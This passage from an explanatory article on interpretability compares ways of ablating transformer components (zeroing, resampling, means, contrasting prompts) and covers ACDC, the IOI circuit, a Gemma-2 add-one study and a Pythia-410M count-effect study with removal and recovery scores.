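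Their best evidence comes from the two small transformers compiled from programs, whose circuits ACDC had recovered perfectly with zeros but poorly with counterfactual activations. Miller's team traced the problem to the circuits used to score ACDC's results. One of the models takes a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" it gives 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. One connection carries the position of each letter to the model's attention head. Strings of the same length have the same positions, so copying that connection's value from one to another changes nothing, while zeroing it removes information that the head needs.

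The answer key included the connection because zeroing it does damage. When Miller's team used a key that listed only the connections needed under resampling, ACDC and versions of the two older pruning methods all recovered the circuits perfectly. The low scores had come from comparing results obtained with one baseline to an answer key based on another.

Patching between contrasting prompts misses components that do the same thing on both. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" leaves out any component that registers that the answer is a country. This suits a researcher who wants only the difference between Merkel and Biden, but the circuit will have gaps for someone who wants a complete account of how the model arrives at "Germany".

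An experimenter can also replace a head's output with its output on unrelated text. Like zeroing, this removes the signal that a name or a country comes next, but it uses a value that the head really produces. The choice of what to remove is therefore separate from the choice of how to remove it. If unrelated text did about as much damage as zeros, the extra damage from zeros would probably be due to the missing signal. If it did much less, the zeros themselves would be causing some of the damage.

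This distinction also divides Miller's team from Li and Janson. Suppose that a head writes the same vector on every IOI prompt and later layers need it. Under Miller's approach, that vector belongs to the circuit if the task includes deciding to output a name. Li and Janson would say that the head contributes nothing, since a constant can replace it perfectly. Both are right about the model, but they disagree about whether a component has to respond to the prompt to count as important.

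Some differences between baselines can't be explained by saying that researchers use them to ask different questions. Means and single values from the same three-name prompts remove the same information, but they gave the IOI circuit different scores. The score also changed with the number of prompts in the mean, though nobody would average seven prompts instead of a hundred to ask a different question. Noise also made head 0-10 look harmful, which was misleading because the head helps with the task.

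Values from a contrasting prompt can also push the model towards a wrong answer, as in the athlete example, but a specific wrong answer can be informative. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studied how Gemma-2 9B learns from examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" to add one to every sum. With 16 examples, the model followed the add-one rule 86% of the time. The team then replaced the outputs of six heads with those from a prompt with correct sums. Accuracy on the add-one rule fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

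After the swap, the model could still add, so the heads must affect the extra step. If zeroing the heads had brought accuracy down to 0%, the model might simply have lost the ability to do arithmetic. The swap can't show whether the model returned to ordinary sums because the heads had stopped adding one, or because their new outputs signalled to later layers that the sums were normal. Ye and colleagues have separate evidence for the first explanation. They added the outputs of these six heads and three weaker ones to a run on a simple copying prompt, such as "2=2" followed by "3=", and the combined effect favoured the next number up.

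Another way to handle the disagreement is to require a set of heads to pass two kinds of test. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, a mix of Bs and Cs, and measured how the logit difference between two unrelated answer words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. They called this change the count effect and looked for small sets of heads responsible for it.

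Their first test sets the heads' outputs to zero:

removal = 1 − |count effect after zeroing| / |original count effect|

If the original effect is 2 and zeroing leaves 0.3, the score is 0.85. But if zeroing damages the model so badly that it gives the same meaningless output for both counts, the score is a perfect 1. The second test guards against this. It replaces the heads' outputs on prompts with 50 Bs with their means on prompts with 150, then does the reverse, and checks how closely the logit difference moves by the full count effect:

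recovery = 1 − |original count effect − change caused by the swap| / |original count effect|

Changes of 1.6 and 2.4 both score 0.8, because overshooting also counts as an error. General damage is unlikely to move the output by the right amount in both directions.

Slightly different heads scored well on the two tests. In three of the four arrangements of the symbols, choosing heads by both scores, rather than by a simpler method, raised recovery by 0.083 to 0.111 but lowered removal by 0.018 to 0.049. Li, Khargonekar and Shen also repeated the tests with eight replacement methods, and the table gives the lowest score from any of them.

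| Arrangement of symbols | Lowest removal score | Lowest recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| All Cs first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

All eight methods showed that the heads contribute to the count effect, but the measured size of the contribution varied. In every arrangement, at least one method gave a removal value below 0.85, the level the team had set for a successful set of heads.
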